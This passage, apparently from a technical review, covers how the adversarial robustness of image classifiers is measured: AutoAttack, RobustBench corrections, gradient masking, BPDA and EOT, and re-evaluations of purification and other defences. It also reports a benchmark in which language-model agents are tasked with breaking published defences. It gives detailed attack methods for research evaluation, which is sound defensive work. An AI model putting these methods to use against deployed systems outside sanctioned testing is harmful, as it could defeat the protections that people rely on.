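Croce and colleagues point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails.

Suppose the attack settles on a perturbation δₐ for some image. This is one of the perturbations that the minimum covers, so

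$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\;\le\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x+\delta_a)=y\big]$$

An image scores 0 if the classifier gets x + δₐ wrong, and no further testing can change that. If the classifier gets it right, the image scores 1, but this may be too high because the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. The accuracy measured under the attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

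A high score can therefore come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the score alone doesn't show which. When two attacks on the same network give different accuracies, the lower one is always the better estimate of robust accuracy. If one attack leaves accuracy at 60% and another leaves it at 40%, robust accuracy is at most 40%, however many other attacks also leave it at 60%.

Comparisons between defences are less reliable than they look, for the same reason. If attacks reduce one network's accuracy to 60% and another's to 55%, the first may still be less robust, because its measured accuracy may be further above its true robust accuracy. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound, though the two bounds can be close. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network for handwritten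 digits whose developers had trained it to allow such proofs. Attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, and the proofs guaranteed 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy on those images is between the two.

### Combining attacks image by image

Most evaluations use several attacks, and it matters how the evaluator combines them. Take ten test images, of which a classifier gets nine right when nobody has altered them. It gets image 10 wrong. Three attacks then give these results:

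| Attack | Correct images it fools | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 60% |
| C | 6 | 80% |
| Best of the three for each image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 30% |

Robust accuracy here is 30%. Its definition puts the minimum inside the sum, so the evaluator has to try every attack on each image, mark the image as wrong if any attack works, and only then take the average. The average accuracy under the three attacks is 67%. An attacker who picked an attack at random would expect that result, but real attackers have no reason to pick at random. The best single attack leaves 60%, which is the right figure only for an attacker who has to use the same attack on every image.

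Without attack C, the combined accuracy would be 40%, because only C makes the model misclassify image 6, even though C looks like the weakest of the three attacks. Adding a weak attack that succeeds on images the others miss is more useful to an evaluator than adding a second strong attack that succeeds on the same images as the first.

Combining attacks can lower accuracy by nearly 100 percentage points more than the best single attack does. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a note on a software library of attacks, imagines n images and n attacks, each of which fools a different image. With 100 of each, any single attack leaves 99% accuracy, but all of them together leave 0%. Goodfellow called this image-by-image combination "attack bundling". Restarting PGD from many random points is a form of attack bundling, since each restart is in effect another attack.

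Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several perturbations before committing to one. A white-box attacker can do this in private on a copy of the model, but the assumption is less realistic for an attacker who doesn't know the image in advance and has little time. Carlini and colleagues observe that the strongest single attack usually lowers accuracy almost as much as all the attacks combined. They still recommend the combined figure because it prevents inconclusive claims such as "our defence does better against attack X and theirs against attack Y".

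Averaging accuracy over attacks causes worse errors. DEEPSEC's table for CIFAR-10 highlighted one kind of adversarial training as the best defence because it had the highest average accuracy over all the attacks. According to Carlini, stronger attacks had already shown it to be less accurate than PGD training under every norm. DEEPSEC also averaged over different norms. A robustness of 60% in its results means that an attacker fails 60% of the time when choosing a norm at random (ℓ∞ with 50% probability, ℓ2 with 45% and a third norm with 5%) and then a random attack for that norm.

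### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune it for each new defence. It runs the attacks in sequence and tries each one only on the images where the previous ones failed to fool the model.

The first attack is Auto-PGD with the usual loss. Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and a poorly chosen size makes a network look more robust than it is. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget, or 16/255 when the budget is 8/255, so that it can cross the whole permitted range. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving it restarts from the best perturbation so far. With 100 steps, the first checkpoints come at steps 22, 41 and 57, and later ones are closer together,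 so the search explores widely at first and then concentrates on the most promising area.

The second attack replaces the loss. The usual loss, −log p, depends on how large the network's scores are, although only their order determines the answer. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1. It assigns a probability of about 0.87 to the top class, and the gradient is useful. If the scores are 500, 300 and 100, the answer for every image stays the same, but the other classes now have probabilities of about 10⁻⁸⁷ or less. The 32-bit numbers that networks normally use round these to zero, so the gradient is zero too and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

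$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r-c}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here c is the score of the correct class, r is the highest score of any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. For scores of 5, 3 and 1, with the top class correct, the value is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the value, because the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally. AutoAttack uses a slightly different version that targets one wrong class at a time, and it tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

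The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the most damaging one within the budget. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class as flat near the current point and moves towards it. The attack succeeds if the final perturbation is within the budget.

The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that move the network's scores towards a wrong answer, using up to 5,000 queries. It is usually the weakest of the four on colour photographs, but it still works when the gradients are misleading.

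The table shows the accuracy under each attack of five of the defences that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 or slightly less. The last column gives the accuracy that each defence's developers had published.

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
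| Level-set control | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% | 58.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Every attack except Auto-PGD with DLR fails badly against at least one defence. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD hardly affects the level-set network, whose scores are so large that most of the gradient is zero. FAB doesn't fool k-winners-take-all on a single image, while Square Attack, often the weakest attack, lowers that defence's accuracy the most. Against bilateral training, the four attacks together lower accuracy almost two points further than the best one alone, because they succeed on different images. On the PGD-trained network, the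 gradient-based attacks all give accuracies within half a point of each other, which is what we should expect from a good estimate but doesn't prove that the figure is right.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks and measured a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which the network's developers had obtained using a PGD variant with 180 restarts, a test that needs far more computation. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

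Chance has almost no effect on AutoAttack's results. Croce and colleagues ran it with four random seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation of the robust accuracy was never more than 0.018 percentage points. Repeating the same test is therefore unlikely to reveal a serious error in an AutoAttack figure. Finding one usually takes a longer search or a different attack.

### The leaderboard's rules and corrections

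RobustBench has three restrictions meant to keep out defences on which AutoAttack is likely to fail. The classifier's gradients must not be zero in general, because Auto-PGD and FAB use them. The classifier must always give the same answer for the same image, since random answers interfere with the attacks and would require a different definition of robust accuracy. It also must not run an optimisation while classifying an image, because computing gradients through this is very difficult or requires an enormous amount of computation. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules could discourage some lines of research, and they plan to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for such defences. Developers must also publish a paper and share the trained network so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. The leaderboard marks results as unverified if the network is missing.

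Since AutoAttack gives only an upper bound, the table has a second column, "best known robust accuracy". This column shows the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other valid evaluation, and it determines the ranking. In the April 2026 copy, 16 of the 99 rows have a best known figure below AutoAttack's. The difference is less than 0.4 points for 12 of them, and the other four rows involve three defences.

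One of the three is k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the image can switch activations on and off, so the gradients are unreliable for finding attacks. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack had lowered the accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. This was suspicious because an attacker with full access to the network should do at least as well as one who can only query it. They ran Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one, and the accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now warns users whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points.

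A second correction concerns a defence that Kang, Ding and colleagues proposed in *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021). They add a layer in which the network's internal description of an image, a list of numbers z, changes over time according to a differential equation. Training pushes these descriptions towards stable equilibrium points, where the equation shrinks any small deviation. In the simplest case, dz/dt = −z, a deviation of 1 shrinks to less than 0.01 after five units of time. In theory, the descriptions of the perturbed image and the original end up at nearly the same point, so both images get the same label.

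Under AutoAttack, a network with this layer had an accuracy of 71.28%, compared with 66.58% for the adversarially trained network that Kang and colleagues started from. But RobustBench also lists a test that adds adversarial examples built against the original network, and these lower the accuracy to 64.20%. Many perturbations that fooled the original network still worked, but AutoAttack had failed to find them through the extra layer.

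The correction that most affected the ranking involves *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. It inserts an operator before each activation function that replaces any internal value within a chosen distance of its training-set average with that average, and leaves other values unchanged. The idea is that small deviations from the average reveal little about the class but give an attacker something to exploit. Adding the operator to the best network on the leaderboard raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, a new record, and hardly changed clean accuracy.

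Inside the band around the average, the operator's output is constant, so its gradient is zero. A zero gradient would block training, so Amini and colleagues add the operator afterwards, but it also blocks an attacker's search. An attacker can get around this by running the network as it is and substituting a smoother function for the operator only when computing gradients. With this change, Auto-PGD lowered the accuracy to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network without the operator. A second MeanSparse network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, also below its accuracy without the operator. RobustBench had not flagged either result as potentially unreliable, so its automatic warning misses some problems.

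Both MeanSparse and the stable neural ODE appeared to improve on an adversarially trained network, but the improvement disappeared under a better attack. There is no longer any evidence that these additions helped, though the corrected figures don't prove that they made the networks weaker, since all the figures are upper bounds. For most other rows the two columns are equal, which may mean that AutoAttack's figure is accurate or that nobody has tried a stronger attack.

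### From one budget to a curve

Each figure so far is for a single budget, and a different budget can change it a lot. In Croce and Hein's tests, one randomised network had a robust accuracy of 9.9% at 8/255 and 48.0% at 4/255. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended plotting accuracy against the budget ε. With an attack such as PGD, each point on that curve requires a new search.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use minimum-norm attacks to get the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget at once. Like FAB, these attacks search for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, so they return a distance d for each image instead of a yes or no. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack has d = 0. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with d > ε.

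Suppose two networks have these distances on five images, in steps of 1/255:

- Network 1: 0, 3, 9, 12, 14
- Network 2: 5, 6, 7, 7, 9

At a budget of 4/255, network 2 gets all five images right and network 1 gets three. At 8/255, network 1 still gets three, but network 2 gets only one. A leaderboard would therefore rank network 2 first at a budget of 4/255 and last at 8/255.

An attack can only overestimate the true distance, so the curve is again an upper bound. To tighten it, Scionis and colleagues take the smallest distance that any attack in a large pool finds for each image, and they call the resulting curve the attack frontier. This is the same image-by-image minimum as in the ten-image example, but it uses distances instead of right and wrong. Their pool has seven basic attacks, including a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD, and they run most of these from several random starting points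 and towards nine wrong classes.

Running the whole pool on every new network would take too much computation, so Scionis and colleagues built smaller sets of attacks with a fixed number of queries per image. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. Their program starts with an empty set and repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack moves the curve furthest toward the frontier per extra query, stopping at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They chose the sets on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per test. Of the 30 networks, 20 were for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.

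The table compares the 12,000-query sets with AutoAttack. The first three columns of results count the networks that the new set left with the same accuracy as AutoAttack did, or less. The "whole curve" column compares the area under each curve. For this comparison, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per network and joined the points. The other columns use only the standard budget for each norm. The ℓ1 norm, which neither CIFAR leaderboard uses, is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

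| Norm | Whole curve, 13 new networks | Standard budget, 13 new networks | Standard budget, all 30 | Mean accuracy compared with AutoAttack, 13 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 20 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 29 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Under ℓ2, other attacks can clearly lower accuracy further than AutoAttack does. The biggest gap was on an ImageNet network, which had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new set of attacks, but its developers had trained it to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. On the four networks trained for ℓ2, the two methods never differed by more than 0.1 points. AutoAttack's weakness under ℓ2 therefore has little effect on the measured accuracy of the networks competing for the top places under that norm.

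Under ℓ∞, the norm used by the best-known leaderboard, AutoAttack is already very close to the best that this pool of attacks can do. At the standard budget it had a small advantage on average, and the results differed by at most 0.9 points on each of the 30 networks. AutoAttack also needed fewer queries, at most about 6,700 per image. Over the whole curve, it reached more than 98% of the optimum on each of the 13 new networks. Scionis and colleagues note that the standard-budget comparison favours AutoAttack, because they had optimised their sets for the whole curve. Even so, if better gradient-based searches could easily find many more ℓ∞ adversarial examples, this experiment should have found more of them.

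The agreement is less reassuring for defences that hide or distort gradients. Every attack in the new pool relies on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool can't properly evaluate such defences. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The frontier is also only the best result from one pool, so a new kind of attack could lower it.

### How rankings change with the budget and the norm

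To see how much a ranking depends on the budget, Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places across those budgets. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

These shifts don't mean that the standard ranking is arbitrary. At a budget of zero, networks rank by clean accuracy, so some ranks inevitably change as the budget grows. Scionis and colleagues saw only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the standard budget, so most rank changes under ℓ∞ seem to happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy counts for more.

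They also propose a ranking that doesn't depend on any single budget. For each image, they take the largest distance that any of the networks achieves, and they use these distances to draw a curve for an imaginary best defence. They score each network by the area under its own curve divided by the area under the imaginary defence's curve. At 8/255, the most robust CIFAR-10 network had 67.9% accuracy and the third had 66.7%, but the third ranks first by this score. The score gives equal weight to all budgets up to the point where the imaginary defence fails on every image, even if changes that large make the image unrecognisable. A developer who expects a particular kind of attacker will learn more from the relevant part of the curve.

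The norm matters more than the budget. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under the 12,000-query sets. The first two are both ResNet-18s from the same paper.

| Norm used in training | ℓ1, ε = 12 | ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4.4% | 65.3% | 57.4% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

Of the two ResNet-18s, the one trained for ℓ∞ is 13 points better under ℓ∞ and 39 points worse under ℓ1. An ℓ1 attacker can change a few pixel values by large amounts, and training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 never includes changes that large. The network trained for all three norms has more even results, but it is less accurate than the ℓ2 network in every column. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the last two networks come from other research groups with their own training methods. It still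 shows that training against more norms doesn't necessarily give better protection against each of them.

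## Why most other defences failed under stronger attacks

Adversarial training, like most of its rivals, has no proof of robustness. It leads the defences without a proof because its measured robustness has changed little as attacks have improved. For example, AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of PGD training by only three points, but that of k-winners-take-all by more than 30. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that, apart from adversarial training, such defences "all end up broken without exception".

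Most other defences add something to the network, such as a filter, a random step or an unusual layer. The addition can make a standard attack fail even if it doesn't make the network more robust, which is part of the reason these defences often failed under stronger attacks. Adversarial training is easy to test because it produces an ordinary network with different weights, which always gives the same answer for the same image and has gradients that anyone can compute.

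### Gradient masking

Gradient masking means that the gradient no longer helps an attacker find nearby adversarial examples, although they still exist. The linear classifier from earlier, with weights (2, −1), has a margin of 0.7 on the input (0.5, 0.3). An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can push that margin down to −0.2, so an adversarial example exists within the budget.

Suppose a defence rounds each input value to one decimal place before classifying it. Rounding doesn't change the original input or its margin. But changing 0.5 to 0.501 doesn't change the rounded value either, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. The classifier looks robust to PGD, but the old perturbation still fools it, because the perturbed input is (0.2, 0.6), which rounding leaves unchanged.

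Adversarial training can mask gradients too, as the collapse of one-step training showed. Training with a good multi-step attack mostly avoids the problem.

The general remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues recommend first asking what attack could defeat the particular defence. They consider tests with non-adaptive attacks necessary but of very limited use.

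### Two ways around a masked gradient

The standard way to attack a component that blocks gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the method that exposed MeanSparse. The attacker replaces the component with a smooth substitute, but only when computing gradients. Rounding barely changes a number, so the substitute can return its input unchanged. In the example, the gradient of the margin is then (2, −1) again, and one step of the fast gradient sign method finds (0.2, 0.6).

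The attacker approximates only the direction of the search and still checks each perturbed image on the real defence. A poor approximation can therefore make the attack miss adversarial examples, but any it finds do fool the defence.

For a defence that makes random choices, the standard answer is expectation over transformation, or EOT. If t is the random transformation that the defence applies to an image, the attacker averages the gradient over n separate draws of t:

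$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)),y)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\delta L\big(f(t_i(x+\delta)),y\big)$$

Suppose that, for one pixel value, the gradient is +1 in 60% of draws and −1 in the other 40%. An attacker who uses one draw moves the pixel the wrong way 40% of the time. Averaging 20 draws reduces this to about 13%, and averaging 100 reduces it to less than 2%. Averaging requires more computation, since a 100-step attack with 20 draws per step needs 2,000 gradients for every image.

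### Re-evaluations of published defences

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described BPDA and the use of EOT against randomised defences. Its attacks broke eight defences, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen in 2020 with adaptive attacks, and similar papers broke ten in 2017 and nine in 2022. More than thirty peer-reviewed defences have now failed in this way, and researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing.

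ME-Net, one of the defences in the 2020 paper, reconstructs each image before classifying it. It kept only low accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks, even though attacks on it produced perturbations that people could interpret, which seemed to be a sign of real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues observed that breaking a defence no longer seemed to require new ideas. According to Zhang and colleagues, attackers now mainly need to apply known techniques rigorously until the defence fails or the techniques run out.

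### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, for example, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their defence, Ensemble everything everywhere, had a robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 figure would have put it close to the best adversarially trained networks.

The method makes several copies of an image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each, and feeds the stack to one network. Classifiers attached to several of the network's layers each score every class. A rule called CrossMax combines these scores by subtracting each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracting each class's highest remaining score across the layers, and finally taking the third-highest result for each class. This is meant to stop an attacker who fools only one or two layers from deciding the answer.

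One unusual piece of evidence supported the defence. If an attacker starts from a blank image and makes unlimited changes to raise the network's score for "cat", the result looks somewhat like a cat. Robust networks often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were informative.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the original evaluation. They plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface, which became much smoother when they fixed the random choices. They also retrained the last layer to guarantee that every image had an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should always find one, but the original attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

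They then built a stronger attack in stages. In the most important stage, they replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked this modified network, and tried the resulting images on the real defence. The table shows the remaining accuracy on 100 test images with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
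| The same, built on the network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

CrossMax did more to make adversarial examples hard to find than to remove them. Its output for each class depends on only a few of the scores, and a small change to the image can change which ones.

Zhang and colleagues trained these networks with the released code and without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported somewhat higher figures for larger networks that they had not released, some of them adversarially trained. A better result is therefore possible, but there is little reason to expect CrossMax itself to produce one.

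The first version of the re-evaluation was also wrong, because of a bug that Fort found. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be many times too large. In the corrected version, one program saves the adversarial images, and a separate one checks the size of the changes and runs the images through the defence.

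### Agents that break defences

AI agents might be able to break defences if doing so mostly takes known techniques and patience. In the benchmark AutoAdvExBench, a language model receives the code of a defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must produce adversarial versions of the images. The attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report results on a benchmark of 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse, and 51 implementations from real research code. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Doing well on the exercises didn't guarantee doing well on the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real defences, while Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%.

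An earlier version of the benchmark paper shows where the agents got stuck. They had to get the defence running as a single function, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and then extend it to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. None of the models could attack any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. The agent also never found a fix when the gradients existed but didn't give a useful direction for the attack.

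The results come from models available by mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. There seem to be no published results for newer models. An agent that could reliably do the work of Zhang and colleagues would also help defenders, who could run it before publishing.

### Diffusion purification

Purification, the main modern rival to adversarial training, cleans the image before classification without changing the classifier. Nie and colleagues introduced its best-known form, DiffPure, in 2022. DiffPure cleans images with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

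The defence first adds random noise z to the incoming image:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\;z$$

Here ᾱ sets how much of the image remains. With ᾱ = 0.9 and pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. An 8/255 perturbation is about 0.06 on this scale, roughly a fifth as large. The diffusion model then removes the noise, often over about 100 steps, and the classifier labels the result. Too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, while too much can turn the image into one of a different class.

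To attack this defence properly, an attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step. The chain rule gives it one step at a time, working backwards from the classifier:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}$$

Each step runs a large network, and the usual software keeps all the network's internal values in memory until it has computed the gradient, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues avoided this by approximating the gradient with the adjoint method, and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

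Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient instead. Their program saves only the intermediate image and the random noise at each step. It then works backwards, rerunning one step at a time to compute that step's gradient before discarding the internal values. This takes about twice as long, but graphics card memory use stays constant regardless of the number of steps.

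PGD and Auto-PGD, both using exact gradients and EOT over 20 draws, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 41.76% and 42.75% respectively on 510 CIFAR-10 images. Two earlier re-evaluations, from 2023 and 2024, had found an accuracy of about 46%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and only 100 images, accuracy with a ResNet-50 classifier was 22%, compared with the 40.93% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

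BPDA hardly works on DiffPure. When Du and colleagues combined it with EOT, DiffPure kept 86.08% accuracy, more than twice its accuracy under an attack using exact gradients. The gap was even larger for an older kind of purifier, which cleans images with 1,500 steps of an energy-based model. A version with smoother internal functions kept 49.80% accuracy under BPDA with EOT, but 6.08% under the exact attack. Both attacks are adaptive by any ordinary definition, so an adaptive attack can still be a poor test of a defence.

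One likely reason is that BPDA wrongly treats the purified image as a close copy of the input. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) found that purification increased the average ℓ2 distance between adversarial images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64. This is also evidence against the popular explanation that purification works by bringing an image back towards the original.

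### How to count success against a random defence

Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If a defence classifies a perturbed image correctly in 90% of its random draws, an attacker who checks the answer after each of 100 steps will almost certainly see at least one error, even if the perturbation never improves. That error should not count as a success, because the next draw will probably give the right answer.

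Du and colleagues therefore save the final adversarial images and classify each one by averaging over 50 purifications. DiffAttack, an earlier attack on DiffPure, looked much weaker under this test. Its developers had reported that it reduced accuracy to 46.88%, but DiffPure kept 61.57% when Du and colleagues reran the attack this way.

Liu and Wei think that even EOT with exact gradients overestimates the robustness of purification, because the attacker optimises against the average of many draws while the defence classifies the image with just one. For diffusion models, the attack directions for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08, and EOT raised the correlation with the best direction for a given draw to only 0.17.

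Liu and Wei fixed the purifier's random draws in advance and let the attacker use the same ones. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. They consider 23.7% the purifier's genuine robustness and attribute the rest of the original accuracy to gradient masking.

Whether that is fair depends on the threat model. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, an attacker knows how the defence makes its random choices, but not necessarily the outcomes of future choices. If a deployed system draws fresh noise for every image, the figure of about 42% applies, though it is only an upper bound. If the attacker can predict the noise or the system reuses it, the lower figure applies. The original figure of 70.64% was far too high in either case.

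### The case for purification and hybrids

Supporters of purification reasonably argue that a purifier can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. It also doesn't depend on one choice of perturbation during training, whereas an adversarially trained network can do badly under a norm it wasn't trained on. The 23.7% accuracy that remained in Liu and Wei's test came from a classifier with no adversarial training, which would normally score close to zero.

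Liu and Wei also offer an explanation for the robustness that remains when the random draws are fixed. Purification then shrinks the region around an image, from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24 in their measurements, so perturbed versions of the image end up close together and fewer of them cross a class boundary. Across several purifiers, stronger compression went with higher robustness, and the best variant in their comparison kept 43.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its draws fixed. Compression gives developers something specific to improve that doesn't rely on confusing the attacker.

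The most promising results come from hybrids, which also train the purifier to help the classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) purifies images with a model that learns to fill in missing patches. Perturbations disturb the relationships between patches, so the defence adjusts the image until the model can reconstruct it well. Fine-tuning the purifier with a classification loss raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.57% to 62.13% under PGD with exact gradients and EOT. DiffPure had 42.20% in the same comparison.

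Dou and colleagues claim an advantage over adversarial training, but they base it on results from AutoAttack, which they say overestimates the robustness of diffusion models. The table lists both of their results beside that of the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, which dates from 2023 and uses a classifier of the same size. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, PGD with EOT |
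|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.35% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.65% | 40.13% | 29.91% |
| SVHN | 61.85% | 66.12% | 55.90% |

Under the attack better suited to the hybrid, it is less accurate than the adversarially trained network on all three datasets, although only by about a point on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy there is slightly higher, 93.11% compared with 91.12%, and the adversarially trained network used a million extra training images. That is a respectable result for a method this new, but larger adversarially trained networks have since passed 70% accuracy under AutoAttack, and purification slows every classification.

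The slowness of purification may be the easier problem to solve. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) cut the time to purify an ImageNet image to about one second, from 47 seconds for an earlier method, and report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. They add more noise, which they conjecture helps by "deceiving white-box attacks". They say the defence doesn't rely on gradient masking, but their conjecture sounds a lot like a description of it.

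### Oscillatory predictive learning

The strongest current challenge is oscillatory predictive learning, which uses neither purification nor adversarial training. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method reaches 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.44% on CIFAR-100. Its training took roughly 1/358 of the computation used for the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which keeps 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

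The network represents features as oscillators, which are points on a circle that start at random positions. In each round of updates, the image and the neighbouring oscillators pull every oscillator towards a new position, so a disturbance to a few of them should fade as the others pull them back. Before learning to classify, the network learns to predict its own representation of one altered view of an image from another view. Its robust accuracy without this first stage was 64.98%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained with the first stage but without oscillators had almost no robust accuracy.

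Habibi and colleagues tested the defence more thoroughly than many developers do. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with a budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| AutoAttack's version for random defences, 20 draws per gradient | 76.63% |
| PGD with 100 steps, 5 restarts and 5 draws per gradient | 76.10% |
| PGD examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

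The last row casts doubt on the headline figure. Its adversarial examples were made without looking at the defence, yet they do six points more damage than AutoAttack with full access. An attacker with full access could have used the same images, so the gradient-based searches must have missed many perturbations that work. Habibi and colleagues note that Square Attack does less damage than AutoAttack, as it should when gradients are informative. By the same reasoning, the ResNet-50 examples should also do less damage than AutoAttack, but they do more. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the result further.

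This network's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.6%, below the adversarially trained network's 73.71%. Examples transferred from another network also revealed a weakness in the stable neural ODE, which likewise relied on internal dynamics to cancel out perturbations.

Randomness is probably not the whole explanation, since Habibi and colleagues also got good results from a version with fixed starting positions. But masking doesn't need randomness, as the rounding example shows. None of their five kinds of test includes an attack designed around the oscillators, and none uses as many as the 100 draws that Zhang and colleagues used against Ensemble everything everywhere.

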